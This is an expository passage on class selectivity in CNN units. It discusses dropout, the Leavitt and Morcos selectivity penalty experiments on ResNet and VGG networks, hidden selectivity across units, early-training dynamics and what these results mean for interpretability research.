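Morcos and colleagues tested the idea that dropout encourages just enough copies. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Accuracy on the training images hardly fell until the share of removed units exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three rates, so copying can't be the only source of their robustness.

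Copying doesn't fully explain the conv5 result either. Five copies of a bed unit would count as five interpretable units, but the number of interpretable units fell. Zhou and colleagues' description of the class information as scattered across the layer fits better. Many units may each carry a little evidence about beds without matching the concept well.

Dropout doesn't always reduce interpretability. When Bau and colleagues removed the usual dropout from the fully connected layers, conv5 had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. The effect may depend on whether dropout acts on the units or on the layers that receive their output. Both methods also change many other things about training, so neither can isolate the effect of selectivity.

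### Adding selectivity to the training objective

Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly, by including it in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ_k y_k log p_k − αS̄

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. S̄ is class selectivity averaged over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training.

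With α = −1, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the right class from 0.50 to 0.57. The penalty is therefore large enough to matter alongside the classification loss, but not to dominate it.

Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes, and a ResNet-20 and a variant of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starts. The table compares ordinary training with training under a penalty.

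| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary | Mean selectivity, penalised | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG-16 variant | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 variant | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

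In the best case, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a 2.5-fold reduction didn't lower accuracy, and a reduction of about 20-fold lowered it by about 2 percentage points. These networks therefore didn't need their usual level of selectivity to reach their usual accuracy.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. At α = 5, the ResNet-18 classified only about 25% of images correctly. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations for the loss. Some units in the ResNet-20 had stopped responding altogether, but a modified ReLU that kept them active recovered little of the lost accuracy. Most ResNet-20 units also still responded to over 80% of images when accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, so they were not scoring high by responding to very few images.

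A network penalized for selectivity could also lower the index just by adding a constant to every unit's output. This wouldn't change which images activate a unit most strongly, so it wouldn't change precision, the share of those images that come from one class. Precision fell too, so the penalty did more than shift the outputs.

Other limits are harder to remove. A mean selectivity of 0.35 means that a typical unit responds only about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others. All three networks used batch normalisation, which lowers selectivity, but the AlexNet with the bed unit did not use it. An AlexNet whose units start out much more selective might lose more accuracy under the same penalty.

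The results are also for overall accuracy, which can hide damage to a few classes. With 200 classes, a 20-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, less than the reported margin of error of about 0.2.

Networks can also be judged on robustness, not just on accuracy on ordinary images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* describes later work by Leavitt and Morcos in which higher selectivity made networks more robust to images deliberately altered to cause errors, while lower selectivity made them more robust to natural distortions.

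### Selectivity hidden between the axes

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading selectivity over several units. In the two-unit example, the rotated bed and lamp signals are less selective than the originals, but a weighted sum of the two recovers the bed signal. Leavitt and Morcos looked for this hidden selectivity in two ways.

The first test compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units in one network that correlate best with weighted sums in another. If one network's representation is only a rotation of the other's, the measured distance between them is zero. Different random starts also produce some distance, so the baseline was the distance between pairs of penalised networks. Penalised and ordinary networks were further apart than this baseline at every penalty tested except the weakest one in ResNet-18. The penalty had therefore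 done more than rotate the representation.

That comparison shows that the representation changed, but not that selectivity disappeared. For the second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that gave the most selective directions, using one set of images for the search and another for the measurement. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in individual units.

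In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity stayed nearly the same at every strength of the penalty. One would expect this close to the output, because the final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the units it receives, so the network can recognise bedrooms only if some weighted sum distinguishes them from other scenes.

This exception matters for scene networks because their object detectors are mostly in the last convolutional layers. For those layers, the experiment shows that a network can work with units that are less selective, but not that it can work without selective directions.

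Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty on selectivity to only part of each network. In the first three layers, it improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and made little or no difference on CIFAR-10. In the last three, it improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by less than half a percentage point, a gain that disappeared as the penalty grew, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reducing selectivity therefore does less harm in early layers. Rewarding selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy.

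### Selective units in early training

If trained networks can work with so little class selectivity, why does ordinary training produce it? *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracks selectivity in ResNet-50s over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four modules, but stayed high in the last.

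In the first and third modules, ablating the most selective units did more damage during the first epochs than later, but even then it did less damage than ablating random units. In the last module, ablating the most selective units did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

The researchers then applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the first three modules. Networks trained under it from the beginning were significantly less accurate, but networks that trained normally for one epoch first were almost as accurate as those without a penalty. The timing made little difference with a weak penalty of α = −1.

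The strength of the penalty could be part of the explanation. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification loss of 6.9 from random guessing among 1,000 classes. A penalty that large could disrupt any learning at the start. But something about the first epoch still seems to matter, because the same penalty did little harm from the second epoch onwards, when the classification loss is smaller and the penalty is larger relative to it.

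The researchers suggest that the network behaves almost linearly at this stage, so later layers can use class signals from early layers as a crude shortcut. They found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly in the first epochs than afterwards, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The study calls early selectivity critical to successful training, which is a little too strong. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks recovered, though this took more than 20 epochs. Early selectivity therefore seems to help training, and a network that is kept unselective later may depend on having been selective early. Rewarding extra selectivity in the first epochs brought no improvement.

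### What a network uses and what it needs

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes from the penalty experiments that studying class selectivity in single units may be a red herring. But a network that could have been trained to work without selective units may still use the ones it has, and removing them could then impair it.

The reply is right about the bed unit. The AlexNet relied on it to recognise youth hostels, and no experiment on another network can change that. If an AlexNet trained under a penalty recognised youth hostels equally well without any bed unit, that would show that bed units are unnecessary for the task, but an explanation of the original network's classifications would still have to mention its bed unit.

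But the reply doesn't show that selective units in general are used. Testing that still requires ablation, and in the fully trained ResNet-50s, ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones only in the last module. The researchers regard the selective units in earlier modules as remnants of early training. In the penalty experiments too, reducing selectivity did the most harm in late layers.

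A network can also rely on information without relying on any single unit that carries it. In the AlexNet trained with dropout on conv5, removing one unit did little harm to any class, even though the network still relied on information that distinguishes bedrooms from waterfalls. The damage was small because training had distributed that information across units.

Repeating Zhou's class-by-class ablations on networks trained with the selectivity penalty would connect the two lines of work. If the worst-affected classes lost as much accuracy as before, units could be vital to particular classes without being selective for them. If the losses shrank, as they did with batch normalisation, selectivity would look more like a cause of class-specific damage than just a correlate of it.
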